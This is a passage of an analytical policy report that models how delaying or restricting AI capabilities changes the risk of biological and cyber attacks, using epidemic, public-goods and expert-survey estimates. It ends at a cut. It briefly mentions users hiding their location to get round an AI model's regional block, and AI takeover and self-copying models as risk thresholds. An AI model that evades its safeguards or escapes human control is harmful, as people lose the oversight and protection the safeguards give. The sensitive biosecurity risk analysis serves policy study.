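Economists have studied a similar contrast in the theory of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they contributed. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, observed that economists had traditionally treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions, but that it is sometimes the smallest contribution (which he called the weakest-link rule) or the largest (the best-shot rule). Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, applied the three rules to computer security and illustrated them with a city's defences. A wall's strength may depend on the builders' total work or on its lowest point. If the city has several walls, only the highest one matters.

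Keeping a capability secret is a weakest-link good, because one developer who publishes or leaks it undoes everyone else's restraint. Stopping attacks by people who already have the capability follows the summation rule if harm is per-actor, because each prevented attack reduces the total harm, but it is also a weakest-link good if the first attack does all the harm. Developing a vaccine is closer to a best-shot good, because one good vaccine can protect everybody.

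Varian shows that adding people makes a system more reliable under summation and less reliable under the weakest-link rule. Under summation, the person with the lowest cost of effort relative to the benefit does the work, and a larger group is more likely to include someone with a very low cost. Under the weakest-link rule, the person with the highest relative cost sets the level for everyone. Suppose developers differ only in what a given level of security costs them, with costs spread evenly between $1 million and $2 million. The highest cost then averages $1.67 million among two developers and $1.9 million among nine. So as training gets cheaper and more developers reach a capability, the least careful one tends to be less careful.

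In Varian's model, adding developers lowers weakest-link security only if the developers differ from one another. Under summation, a regulator can fine whoever could have prevented the failure at the lowest cost. Under the weakest-link rule, Varian finds that everyone must meet a common standard of care and pay if they fall short. Export controls or licences that cover most developers but leave out the least careful one would do little for secrecy, although they may still reduce the number of possible leaks.

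### Attacks that spread by themselves

Unlike a bomb, a pathogen or a computer worm copies itself, so the harm it does depends on R, the average number of further cases that each case causes. If R is below 1, every outbreak eventually dies out. One case leads on average to R more, then R², then R³, for a total of 1/(1 − R) including the first. A release that infects one person therefore causes an average of two cases in total at R = 0.5, ten at R = 0.9 and a hundred at R = 0.99. Nearly everyone can still be infected after each outbreak, so the harms from separate releases add up, as in the per-actor structure.

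When R is above 1, an outbreak can still die out by chance in its first few cases. If it gets past them, it grows until it runs short of people to infect or somebody stops it. Suppose the number of people each case infects follows a Poisson distribution, the pattern that arises from many small, independent chances of infection. The probability z that a release takes off is the positive solution of z = 1 − e^(−Rz). At R = 1.5, z is 58 percent. The chance that at least one of three releases takes off is 1 − 0.42³, or 93 percent, so a fourth attacker adds little.

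The same equation gives the size of the epidemic in the simplest textbook model, in which everyone mixes with everyone else, recovery brings lasting immunity and nobody takes precautions. At R = 1.5, 58 percent of the population eventually catches the disease. If the same pathogen is released again, only 42 percent of people are still susceptible, so each case causes 1.5 × 0.42 = 0.63 others, and the outbreak ends after about three cases on average. The risk from that one pathogen therefore has an almost pure first-attacker structure, but an attacker with a different pathogen, to which the survivors have no immunity, starts again at the full R.

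Releases can also fail often even when the average R is above 1. If one case in ten infects 15 people and the rest infect nobody, R is 1.5, but a single case starts an epidemic only 6 percent of the time. Eleven such releases would give an even chance of an epidemic. Until a release succeeds, each one adds nearly as much risk as the one before, and limiting the number of attackers is almost as valuable as in the per-actor structure. A better-equipped attacker could infect many people at once, and fifty initial cases would raise the chance of an epidemic to 96 percent.

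A delay is most valuable here if defenders use it to bring R below 1. Cutting R from 3 to 2 lowers the take-off probability only from 94 to 80 percent. Cutting it from 1.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability from 58 percent to zero. At an R of 0.9, a release causes ten cases on average. Cleaner indoor air, rapid testing and faster vaccines all reduce R, and together they might turn a first-attacker threat into a much smaller per-actor one.

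### When the first attack changes what follows

People react to attacks. Governments may tighten security, which makes later attacks rarer, or the publicity may inspire imitators. Let c be the attack rate after the first attack, as a multiple of the rate before it. The first attack happens with probability 1 − e^(−Λ), where Λ is again the expected number of attacks if nobody reacts. The expected number of later attacks would then be Λ − (1 − e^(−Λ)), and the reaction multiplies this by c. The expected total is therefore

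(1 − c)(1 − e^(−Λ)) + cΛ.

With c = 0 this is the first-attacker formula, and with c = 1 it is the per-actor formula. Values in between give a weighted average of the two. The table shows what happens when slower diffusion halves Λ from 3 to 1.5.

| Effect of the first attack on the attack rate | Expected attacks, Λ = 3 | Expected attacks, Λ = 1.5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero (c = 0) | 0.95 | 0.78 | 18% |
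| Halves (c = 0.5) | 1.98 | 1.14 | 42% |
| No change (c = 1) | 3.00 | 1.50 | 50% |
| Doubles (c = 2) | 5.05 | 2.22 | 56% |

If society strengthens its defences sharply after an attack, even ordinary bombings resemble the first-attacker structure, because society suffers about one attack however many people could carry one out. Imitation has the opposite effect. Halving Λ then prevents more than half of the attacks, because it sometimes prevents the one that would have inspired the rest. If every attack inspires others, including the imitations, the arithmetic is the same as for a disease with R below 1. For example, if each attack prompts half a further attack on average, the total doubles.

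Researchers and officials react strongly to crises. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) reviews examples from medicine. Most parts of the US National Institutes of Health kept a similar funding rank between 1980 and 2010. The large exception was the institute for infectious diseases, whose budget grew quickly in response to AIDS and again in the 2000s in anticipation of bioterrorism. Covid-19 led to more clinical trials than would be expected even from its potential death toll, and about 5 percent of new scientific papers after May 2020 concerned it.

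Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, describe a similar pattern in the detection of secret weapons programmes. The discovery of Iraq's programme in 1991 led to broader inspection powers, and the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network led investigators to combine trade, shipping and other data. In their model, concealment improves along a smooth S-shaped curve, driven by commercial technology, while detection improves in occasional jumps. They start detection at 50 and concealment at 20 on an arbitrary scale, so the model shows how the lead could switch between them but doesn't predict when.

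If defences improve only after a crisis, a delay without any attacks achieves little, and a small attack before a catastrophic one could save more people than it kills. Clancy notes that forecasters think a survivable engineered pandemic is much more likely than one that causes extinction, so the world may well get such a warning. The growth in biodefence funding is more encouraging, since it shows a government preparing for a much worse attack than any it had suffered.

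### When a few attacks do most of the harm

Suppose that out of every 100 attacks, 99 kill a hundred people each and one kills a million. The average attack then kills about 10,000 people, almost entirely because of the large one. Total deaths across the 100 attacks are only 1 percent higher than deaths from the worst attack alone.

The risk is per-actor, even though one attack causes most of the deaths in that record and a historian might see a first-attacker structure in it. Nobody knows in advance which attack it will be, and the fiftieth attacker has the same one-in-a-hundred chance of killing a million people as the first. Halving the number of attacks therefore halves the expected number of deaths.

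Statisticians often describe such heavy-tailed harm with a power law, in which the chance that an attack does more than x units of harm is proportional to x^(−α). The smaller α is, the more the largest events dominate. With α = 0.5, the total harm from a long series of attacks averages only 1/(1 − α) = 2 times the harm from the largest one. Doubling the number of attacks makes the typical worst attack about four times as large, because there are more chances for an extreme one. This growth has to stop somewhere, since no attack can kill more people than exist, but until then slower diffusion prevents more than a proportionate share of the typical harm. If the worst attacks would end civilisation, the chance of suffering one follows the first-attacker formula, with Λ counting only attacks of that size.

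Heavy tails also make past attacks a misleading guide to future harm. In the example with a million deaths, there is an 82 percent chance that none of the first 20 attacks is large. If none is, officials who judged the threat by those 20 would estimate the harm at a hundred deaths per attack, a hundredth of the true average, and would undervalue any delay by the same factor.

### Defences that improve with time

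A simple formula shows how much harm Toner's adaptation buffer prevents. Suppose the harm each capable actor does per year halves every H years as defences improve, and a policy delays everyone's access to the capability by d years. Harm per actor at each stage of the spread is then multiplied by 2^(−d/H). With H = 2 and a delay of six months, this factor is 0.84, so the delay removes about 16 percent of all later harm.

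| Delay | Harm per actor halves every year | Every 2 years | Every 5 years | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 16% | 8% | 3% | 0% |
| 6 months | 29% | 16% | 7% | 0% |
| 1 year | 50% | 29% | 13% | 0% |
| 2 years | 75% | 50% | 24% | 0% |

In the last column, delay only postpones the harm, although fewer attacks happen by any fixed date, as in the earlier per-actor examples. The percentages don't depend on how fast the capability spreads, because the delay moves the whole process later. A restriction removes less of the harm if it holds back only the first few holders and later ones arrive on their original dates.

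If harm per actor halves every two years, the four-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability reported by AISI removes 11 to 18 percent of the harm compared with immediate open release. If defenders can halve the harm every six months, the same lag removes 37 to 55 percent. Removing 90 percent at the slower pace would take a delay of 6.6 years. Forecasting a capability six months earlier reduces harm as much as releasing it six months later, if defenders act on the forecast.

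Improving defences matter even more in a first-attacker structure, because they can make the expected number of attacks finite. If a hundred people each have a constant 1 percent attack rate a year, one of them is certain to succeed eventually. If improving defences halve that rate every two years, the total expected number of attacks is 2.9, and the chance that none ever happens is 6 percent. A six-month delay raises that chance to 9 percent, and a two-year delay raises it to 24 percent.

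Small annual changes have large effects over long periods. Sotos calculates that a median survival time of 600 years falls to about 190 if the number of capable actors grows by 1 percent a year. If better defences instead lowered the attack rate by 1 percent a year, the chance of ever suffering the catastrophe would be 11 percent, the same as over a hundred years at the initial rate.

There is little evidence on whether defences halve the harm in one year, in five or not at all. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes current efforts to build resilience to AI as uneven and largely untested. Progress may also come in jumps, as it did with nuclear inspections. If the harm halves in a single step every two years, a six-month delay has a one-in-four chance of including a step, and otherwise the attacker meets the same defences as without the delay.

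*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models an attacker's capability as growing at the rate μe^(−θP) − δ, where μ is the growth rate without any prevention, δ is the rate at which old techniques stop working, P is the amount of prevention and θ is its effectiveness. Prevention slows the growth because it leaves fewer targets worth developing attacks for. If μ is 60 percent a year and δ is 20 percent, an attacker facing no prevention improves by 40 percent a year, and enough prevention to cut μ to a third of its value stops the improvement. In such a model, the benefit of early prevention compounds, so strengthening defences at the start of a delay is worth more than doing the same work at the end.

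Withholding a model can slow defenders. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that open release lets defenders run a model locally, respond faster and build shared safety tools. If defences improve at half their usual speed during a six-month delay because defenders lack the model, the benefit of the delay falls from 16 to 8 percent. The framework concludes that the same model can be too dangerous to release in one society and acceptable in another, depending on how resilient each is at the time. Under the assumptions in the table, a model that is too dangerous now could also become acceptable in the same society a few years later.

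### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can avoid that drawback by giving the model to defenders first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this as a race over software flaws. The defender must find a flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. The attacker only needs to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a shipped patch. Each step has some probability of succeeding each week, and a better AI model raises these probabilities.

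With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the paper gives the attacker a 31 percent chance per week of finding a flaw and then a 26 percent chance per week of writing an exploit. The average wait for each step is one divided by its weekly chance, so the attacker needs about seven weeks in total. A defender with the same model needs about ten weeks to ship a patch, and full installation takes another nine. With the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker would need nearly 12 weeks. If only the defender has Mythos, the patch therefore ships before the attacker has an exploit, on average.

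This explains the paper's main result. When both sides move together from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to Mythos, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender is hardly better off. The defender does benefit from having a better model than the attacker. In the case with two flaws, the best head start is 24 weeks, which brings the frequency of attacks back down to 0.27.

The 24-week figure depends heavily on the inputs. Landolt and colleagues took the weekly chances from a panel of five simulated experts, all run on one language model. They chose the penalty for delay themselves, from a range in which neither immediate release nor permanent withholding is automatically best. With one flaw instead of two, the best head start is 12 weeks. The conclusion that some head start is best is more robust. It held in 80 to 95 percent of the simulations that varied the panel's estimates.

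The model also assumes that the attacker has only the older AI model for the whole head start, with no theft and no rival release. At Commey's baseline rate, sophisticated adversaries have a 35 percent chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks. In one of his less favourable examples, defenders need two years on average to deploy their protection and adversaries need three months to find a substitute. A one-year head start then succeeds 11 percent of the time, and an unlimited one would succeed about as often. His baseline gives a best head start of 1.72 years, almost four times Landolt's figure, but he warns against treating it as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year limit he imposed. Together, the two papers give good reason to let defenders go first, but little guidance on how long the head start should be.

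### A year's delay to the "time of perils"

Clancy, a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, weighs a delay against everything society would give up for it. In his model, a "time of perils" begins when biology enables small groups to engineer deadly viruses. From then on, everyone faces an extra chance d of dying each year. A one-year pause in all science would postpone the danger by a year but also postpone the benefits of science.

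He introduces the trade-off with a parent whose child is born just as the perils begin. An extra year of science exposes the child to one more year of danger, which adds a probability d of dying. If the child dies, the grandchild is never born, so the expected loss is 2d lifetimes. The extra science makes the grandchild's life about 0.125 percent better through higher income and 0.26 percent better through longer life. The gain equals the loss when d is half the sum of those two figures, or about 0.2 percent a year, and the parent should prefer the pause if the danger is greater than that.

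The full model has these main parameters:

| Parameter | Value |
|---|---|
| Start of the time of perils | 15 years from now (about 2038) |
| Delay before science benefits the average person | 74 years |
| Income growth from technology, normally | 1% a year |
| The same, for the one year affected by the pause | 0.75% |
| Share of gains in life expectancy due to science | 56% |
| Yearly chance that past trends stop being a guide | 2% |

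The last of these matters most for the value of delay. Clancy expects that something, perhaps transformative AI, will eventually change the world so much that present trends no longer apply. With a 2 percent chance each year, this change takes 50 years on average to arrive. If the perils start a year later and the change comes when it would have anyway, people live through one less year of danger.

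He bases d on a forecasting tournament. The median answers of its superforecasters, people with strong records in short-term prediction, imply 0.0021 percent a year, and those of its biosecurity specialists imply 0.0385 percent. Both are well below the level at which a pause breaks even, which is about 0.15 percent in the main model and 0.13 percent in a version with a more realistic account of health. Without any perils, a dollar spent on science does 331 times as much good in the main model as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year. The specialists' estimate lowers that to 239 times, so the danger cancels more than a quarter of the benefit, but a pause still appears to do more harm than good.

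Extinction can reverse this result. The deaths in the main model are per-actor harm because each year of peril adds more, but extinction can happen only once and also destroys the future. The expected loss from an extra year of peril is roughly the yearly chance of extinction multiplied by the value of the future that would be lost. The specialists' answers imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 4,400, which accounts for more than half of the extra deaths they expect. On that estimate, the pause is worthwhile if the future beyond the present era is worth more than about 100 to 500 years of the world's current welfare. The superforecasters' answers imply a yearly chance of about 1 in 625,000, so the future would have to be worth more than roughly 19,000 to 91,000 years of current welfare. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters.

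His break-even figures don't carry over directly to AI policy, because pausing all science to delay one danger sacrifices far more benefits than withholding a model or blocking only its most dangerous uses. In the parent's calculation, a restriction that achieved the same year of delay with a hundredth of the lost benefits would break even at a d of 0.002 percent. That is about the superforecasters' estimate and a twentieth of the specialists', so even moderately pessimistic forecasts would justify the restriction.

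Two of Clancy's variations show when a delay is worth less. In one, the perils have already begun or nobody can postpone them, perhaps because the dangerous knowledge is already in published papers and AI will make it usable in any case. A pause then has drawbacks but no benefits, however great the danger. In the other, science eventually ends the perils by producing better defences. A pause that delays the danger and the defences equally postpones the dangerous period without shortening it.

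Clancy also calculates how much safer an extra year of science would have to make the world to compensate for bringing the danger forward. It would have to make a lasting cut of about 2 percent in the yearly risk of extinction, because the period of peril lasts 50 years on average and one more year lengthens it by a fiftieth. He estimates that a year of ordinary scientific progress reduces conventional risks of death by only 0.26 percent. Research aimed specifically at vaccines and detection would probably reduce risk more per year than science as a whole, and a restriction that spares such research can delay the danger without delaying the defences.

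## Expert estimates of the risk of biological attack

To apply the formal models to a real threat, analysts need an estimate of Λ, the expected number of attacks. For cyberattacks, they can start from decades of breach reports, but there is no such record for biological attacks because nobody has yet caused an epidemic through terrorism. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) therefore treats structured questioning of experts as the critical source of estimates in biology, and recommends panels that include specialists in biological weapons and biodefence. These estimates are judgements, and even well-informed people differ by factors of ten or more.

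### A model of lone attackers

In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), Luca Righetti of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) estimates the risk by multiplying six quantities. He considers only epidemics started by "lone wolves", meaning one to five people who take no direction from a state or terrorist organisation. He defines an epidemic as an outbreak of contagious disease that kills more than 10,000 people within three years. Because he leaves out states, larger groups and non-contagious weapons, he suggests reading his results as a lower bound on the biological risk from AI.

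The first quantity is the number of people with a given education who could afford the equipment. The second is the share of them who could make a virus about as complex as influenza in a working laboratory. The third is the share of those who would get past the obstacles outside the laboratory, such as suppliers' checks and the police. Multiplying these three gives the number of capable actors. The fourth is the share who would spend at least a month of a given year trying to make a weapon. The table shows Righetti's central values for today and for a scenario in which AI coaches people through the laboratory work and the planning.

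| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science and technology graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with the means | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus, today | 20% | 1% | 0.1% |
| Could make a virus, with AI | 40% | 11% | 1% |
| Of those, share who get past other obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Would try in a given year, today | 0.3 per million | 0.03 per million | 0.01 per million |
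| Would try in a given year, with AI | 0.3 per million | 0.06 per million | 0.02 per million |

Righetti's tables label the fourth row as the share who would be caught or stopped, but his calculation uses it as the share who get through.

The experts Righetti interviewed disagreed strongly about the laboratory work. Some thought that even a biologist with a doctorate would struggle outside their own specialism, while others thought that most novices could succeed with online resources. Righetti also estimates, from past plots and a survey of forecasters, that about half of would-be attackers drop out each time the required effort doubles. Of those willing to work for one month, about a third would last three months and 8 percent would last a year. Yet the survey implies that 85 percent of graduates' successes would come from people who put in at least six months. To add many capable attackers,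 an AI system would have to let novices succeed within the few months that most would keep trying.

The evidence on willingness is even weaker. Past attempts to obtain biological weapons suggest about 0.01 serious attempts per million graduates per year. Righetti compares this with known plots to assassinate US presidents, which suggest about 0.1 per million people. Forecasters estimated 1 to 100 per million for biologists with doctorates, but he suspects that some misread the question, and he gives more weight to the historical comparisons.

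The fifth quantity is the chance that a release causes an epidemic, which he puts at about 20 percent. He multiplies a 40 percent chance that any known design could spread widely by a 50 percent chance that the attacker picks such a design and an 80 percent chance that it then takes hold. This gives 16 percent, which he rounds up. The sixth is the average number of deaths if an epidemic takes hold. He puts this at 2.5 million, with a range from 100,000 to 10 million, based mainly on natural pandemics.

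Righetti ran the model many times with values drawn from the range for each quantity. He also paid six subject experts and five superforecasters to review the model and give their own estimates. The table shows medians, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

| | Today | With AI, before any safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Capable actors | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
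| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Reviewers: yearly chance | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Reviewers: expected deaths per year | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

The reviewers' medians are close to Righetti's, but they had read his draft and his reasoning before answering, which weakens the agreement as evidence. Their individual answers varied widely, and for some quantities one reviewer's 90 percent range did not overlap with another's.

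### Eleven times the actors, seven times the risk

In the AI scenario, the number of capable actors grows 11-fold but the yearly risk of an attack grows only sevenfold. Multiplying the central values for each group shows why. The totals below differ slightly from Righetti's because his come from simulations. An attack here means the release of a biological agent, and about one release in five would cause an epidemic.

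| Group | Capable actors, today | Capable actors, with AI | Attacks per century, today | Attacks per century, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biologists with doctorates | 20,000 | 40,000 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Graduates | 52,000 | 572,000 | 0.2 | 3.4 |
| Others | 52,000 | 520,000 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Total | 124,000 | 1,132,000 | 0.8 | 5.7 |

Biologists with doctorates make up a sixth of today's capable actors but account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks. AI mostly adds people from the other two groups, whom Righetti assumes to be much less likely to attempt an attack. The average attack rate per capable actor therefore falls by about a quarter, and harm grows somewhat more slowly than the number of actors. The risk is mixed, but much closer to per-actor than to first-attacker.

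Righetti also doubled the willingness of graduates and others, on the grounds that better odds would tempt more people to try. Without that change, the fall would be steeper and the risk would grow about fourfold. Four reviewers argued that people with technical degrees are less likely to become radicalised, and two argued the opposite. If education made no difference to willingness, the risk would rise in proportion to the number of capable actors. The six subject experts, taken alone, expected the number of actors to grow nearly fivefold, from 75,000 to 350,000, and the yearly risk to triple, from 0.2 to 0.6 percent.

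The effects of success and willingness also multiply. In Righetti's model, raising graduates' laboratory success rate to 10 percent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising only their willingness to one per million leaves them below 33,000. Raising both takes the figure above 100,000. An AI system that made attacks easier and also made more people want to attempt them would be far more dangerous than either change alone suggests.

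If the yearly risk is 1.05 percent, Λ is about 0.11 over ten years, counting only attacks that cause epidemics. The chance of at least one epidemic is about 10 percent, and only one in twenty of the expected epidemics would be a second or later one. So even if the first epidemic did all the harm, preventing a small share of attacks would be worth 90 percent as much as in the per-actor structure. With the reviewers' 0.6 percent, it would be worth 94 percent as much. At the top of Righetti's interval, a yearly risk of 12.75 percent, Λ reaches 1.4 over ten years and prevention would be worth only 26 percent as much.

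These estimates suggest that restriction can still limit the risk after many people can already make a pathogen, contrary to a common argument that it would come too late. Righetti thinks some 89,000 people can make one today, but he expects them to cause an epidemic less than once in 600 years because hardly any of them want to. If another 900,000 people gained the ability, the risk would rise nearly in proportion to their number.

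### What a month's delay is worth

Righetti's AI scenario adds 12,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching it a month later would prevent about 1,000 deaths. That figure falls to 500 with the reviewers' median estimates, and to about 170 with those of the six subject experts, who expected deaths to rise only from 5,000 to 7,000 a year. Righetti values each death prevented at $8.75 million, in line with US government practice, so preventing 1,000 deaths is worth almost $9 billion. A month's delay would be worthwhile if it cost society less than that in lost benefits.

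The calculation assumes that no other developer releases an equally capable model during the month. It also assumes that the model has no effective safeguards. A model that ran on a company's servers and reliably refused dangerous requests would add far fewer than 12,000 deaths a year, so the figure fits an open-weight release or a stolen model better than an ordinary commercial launch.

The calculation also compares two constant levels of risk, as though the full danger arrived on the day AI crossed the threshold. Attackers would need months to prepare, but this matters little if the delay moves the whole process back by a month and defences still arrive on their original date. If defences halve the added harm every two years, as in an earlier example, the added deaths total about 35,000 over all future years. A month's delay prevents 2.8 percent of them, which is again about 1,000. If defences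 never improve, or also arrive a month later, the delay postpones the deaths without preventing any.

The estimate of 1,000 may also be too low. Righetti's 2,000 and 14,000 are medians, but the expected number of lives saved by a delay depends on the mean, which accounts for the small chance that the risk is far higher. If his results roughly follow a lognormal distribution, a skewed curve with a long upper tail, the width of his intervals implies means about four times as large, or 8,000 deaths a year today and 58,000 with AI. A month's delay would then prevent about 4,000 deaths. The same method applied to the reviewers' figures gives about 2,600. Most of the increase comes from unlikely cases with many willing attackers or very deadly epidemics, which experts know least about.

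### What larger surveys found

Righetti drew several of his inputs from a larger survey that he helped to write, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025). Williams, Righetti and colleagues asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters for the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3 percent. This includes laboratory accidents, which Righetti suggests may partly explain why it is higher than his own estimate of 0.15 percent.

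The median estimate of the yearly risk rose to 1.5 percent when respondents assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most respondents did not expect this until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025. Taken literally, the survey implies that the yearly risk is now about 1.5 percent.

Later forecasts don't support that reading. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report that 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists, asked at least four months after o3's result, gave a median probability of 0.3 percent for a similar event in 2028. Either they thought the virology test was weak evidence about real attacks, or people answering hypothetical questions overestimate how much they will change their minds. The median fell to 0.2 percent after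 they learned that AI models from mid-2025 had given novices no significant help in a laboratory trial. Individual answers varied widely, with the middle half in the first round ranging from 0.005 to 1 percent.

Parry and colleagues also asked how the risk would change if a future trial found that AI enabled more novices to succeed. The answers directly test how the risk is structured.

| Novices who succeed with AI | Median yearly risk of an outbreak |
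|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 1.3% |

The forecast risk rises in a nearly straight line with the share of novices who succeed. Each extra percentage point of successful novices adds about 0.02 percentage points of risk, and slightly more at the top of the range than at the bottom. If no novices succeeded, the risk on this line would be about 0.2 percent, from accidents, trained biologists and other sources that don't depend on novices. Because of this background risk, a fivefold rise in success only about doubles the total. The forecasters therefore seem to treat novices as a per-actor risk, with each successful novice adding about the same amount to a fixed background. They expected 11 percent of novices to succeed with AI by 2030, which on this line means a yearly risk of about 0.4 percent.

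In the first survey, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25 percent if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the survey, the estimate fell to 0.4 percent with two sets of safeguards. In the first set, developers would keep the parameters of frontier models private and prevent users from getting around the models' refusals. In the second, major economies would require suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. Together, they would remove about 90 percent of the risk added by AI.

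That estimate doesn't show how much keeping model parameters private would achieve on its own. Screening would also obstruct an attacker with an open-weight model, who would still need materials. If screening provides most of the protection, delaying an open release until screening is mandatory would capture much of the benefit of never releasing the model. The delay would also give defenders a specific task to finish during Toner's adaptation buffer.

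*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports figures that look much more alarming, from a three-round survey of 272 AI experts. Their mean estimate was a more than 10 percent chance that AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks would cause a catastrophe within five years, even with practical countermeasures, or more than 2 percent a year. But the category covers every kind of weapon as well as hacking, and a financial loss of $100 billion counts as a catastrophe even if nobody dies. A few very high answers can also pull up the mean. The figures are compatible with a biological risk well below 1 percent a year.

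### The cost of open release

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates that open-weight models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause about 100,000 more expected deaths a year than if such models stayed private and had good safeguards. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he takes to have killed about 30 million people. He thinks open release would raise the chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. An increase of 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching his total requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or some chance of much worse pandemics.

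Greenblatt's estimate is about eight times the 12,000 added deaths in Righetti's scenario. Much of the gap comes from the difference between medians and means. On the lognormal assumption, Righetti's model gives a mean of about 50,000 added deaths a year, within a factor of two of Greenblatt's.

Greenblatt nevertheless thinks that people who worry mainly about AI systems escaping human control should not campaign against releasing these models. Researchers outside the big companies can study and modify open-weight models, and wide access shows the public what AI can do. He expects both to reduce the risk of an AI takeover, which he puts at roughly 30 percent. He expects takeover and other causes together to kill about 20 percent of humanity, or 1.6 billion people. If each year of open access reduced that expected toll by one part in 16,000, or about 100,000 deaths, it would prevent as many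 deaths as it caused.

The trade-off depends on his view of takeover. He says that if he expected society to handle later risks reasonably well, the deaths would probably not be worth accepting, and that open release would be harmful if it did not help with these larger problems. He doesn't argue for release, because the deaths are likely and the benefit is uncertain. He wants developers who do release such models to remove virology from the training data and to support DNA screening. He would probably consider open release harmful once models could greatly speed up AI research, copy themselves and survive without human help, or speed up the development of new biological weapons.

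Some critics think the estimate is too high, because terrorists already ignore many cheap ways of killing large numbers of people, which suggests that very few of them want to maximise deaths. Greenblatt agrees that the scarcity of such people lowers the risk substantially, but he doubts that anyone can rule out a handful of fairly competent attempts. Other critics think that 0.1 percentage points is too low. The estimate also depends on publicity. Greenblatt worries that a few widely reported incidents could lead others to imitate them, as has happened with mass shootings in the United States.

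Open release of the largest models may help safety research less than supposed, because safety researchers have made little use of them and mostly work with smaller ones, which are cheaper to run. If so, developers could release small models for research and withhold the most capable ones for longer, with little harm to safety work. Greenblatt acknowledges that giving outside researchers better access to private models would also weaken the case for open release.

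### What would make the first attack decisive

Biological attack would become a first-attacker risk in practice only if the first epidemic did most of the possible harm and other attackers were likely to cause one even if the first attacker did not. Neither condition holds in Righetti's central estimates. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would leave more than 99.9 percent of humanity alive, so a second one with a different virus could do about as much damage.

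The next table shows what it would take to meet the second condition, starting from Righetti's AI scenario. The last column assumes that the first epidemic does all the harm, and gives the value of preventing a small share of attacks as a percentage of its value in the per-actor structure.

| Change to the AI scenario | Λ over ten years | Value of a small reduction |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.11 | 90% |
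| Every release causes an epidemic | 0.53 | 59% |
| Ten times as many people willing to try | 1.1 | 35% |
| Everyone with the means can make and release a virus | 10 | Almost zero |

More reliable pathogens alone would not be enough, because the chance that a release causes an epidemic can rise only fivefold, from 20 to 100 percent. Willingness to attack could rise by more than that. Righetti's rates for today imply two or three serious attempts a year worldwide, nearly all by people who would fail. There is little public evidence to check this against. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) cites five cases, disclosed by Anthropic, in which users concealed their countries while asking its Claude model for help with enhancing pathogens or toxins. Five suspicious cases at one company make two or three attempts a year look plausible, or even low. But the users may have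 hidden their location only to get round a regional block, and asking for help takes much less commitment than a month's work on a weapon.

The last row describes an AI system that removes the need for skill, so that all 220 million people with the means could succeed. Even at one attempt per several tens of millions of people, there would be about one engineered epidemic a year. If only half of those people had access, there would be half as many epidemics, which would be a large benefit unless the first was so deadly that later ones hardly mattered.

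Greater lethality would change the first condition. In a second scenario, Righetti supposes that AI also helps attackers find viruses with greater epidemic potential. The yearly chance of an epidemic rises only from 1.05 to 1.3 percent, but average deaths per epidemic rise from 2.5 million to 10 million, and expected deaths reach 52,000 a year. The six subject experts put expected deaths at 68,000 a year. Guerra (2026), in *Newly created viruses are a warning*, reports that scientists have recently used AI to produce novel viruses, and urges governments to build layered defences before the capability matures. A novel virus does not necessarily spread between people, and even after an epidemic that killed 10 million, a second could do similar harm. The first attack would be decisive only in something closer to Bostrom's scenario, in which a single release kills billions.

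Slowing the spread would help even if attacks were as rare as Righetti expects. In Righetti's second scenario, where Λ is 0.13 over ten years, halving the number of equally dangerous actors would cut the chance of the catastrophe from 12 to 6 percent.

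## Tests of how far AI widens the pool of capable attackers

Righetti's AI scenario assumes that AI coaching would raise the share of science and technology graduates who could make a virus from 1 percent to 11 percent. Researchers can test assumptions like this by giving an AI model to some people, withholding it from others, and counting how many in each group succeed at a task.

Such tests also affect how analysts should measure the spread of dangerous capabilities. If a million people download an open-weight model, the pool of capable actors grows only by the number who couldn't carry out an attack before and now can. This excludes virologists who already had the skill and novices who still fail with the model's help.

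### Novices in a laboratory

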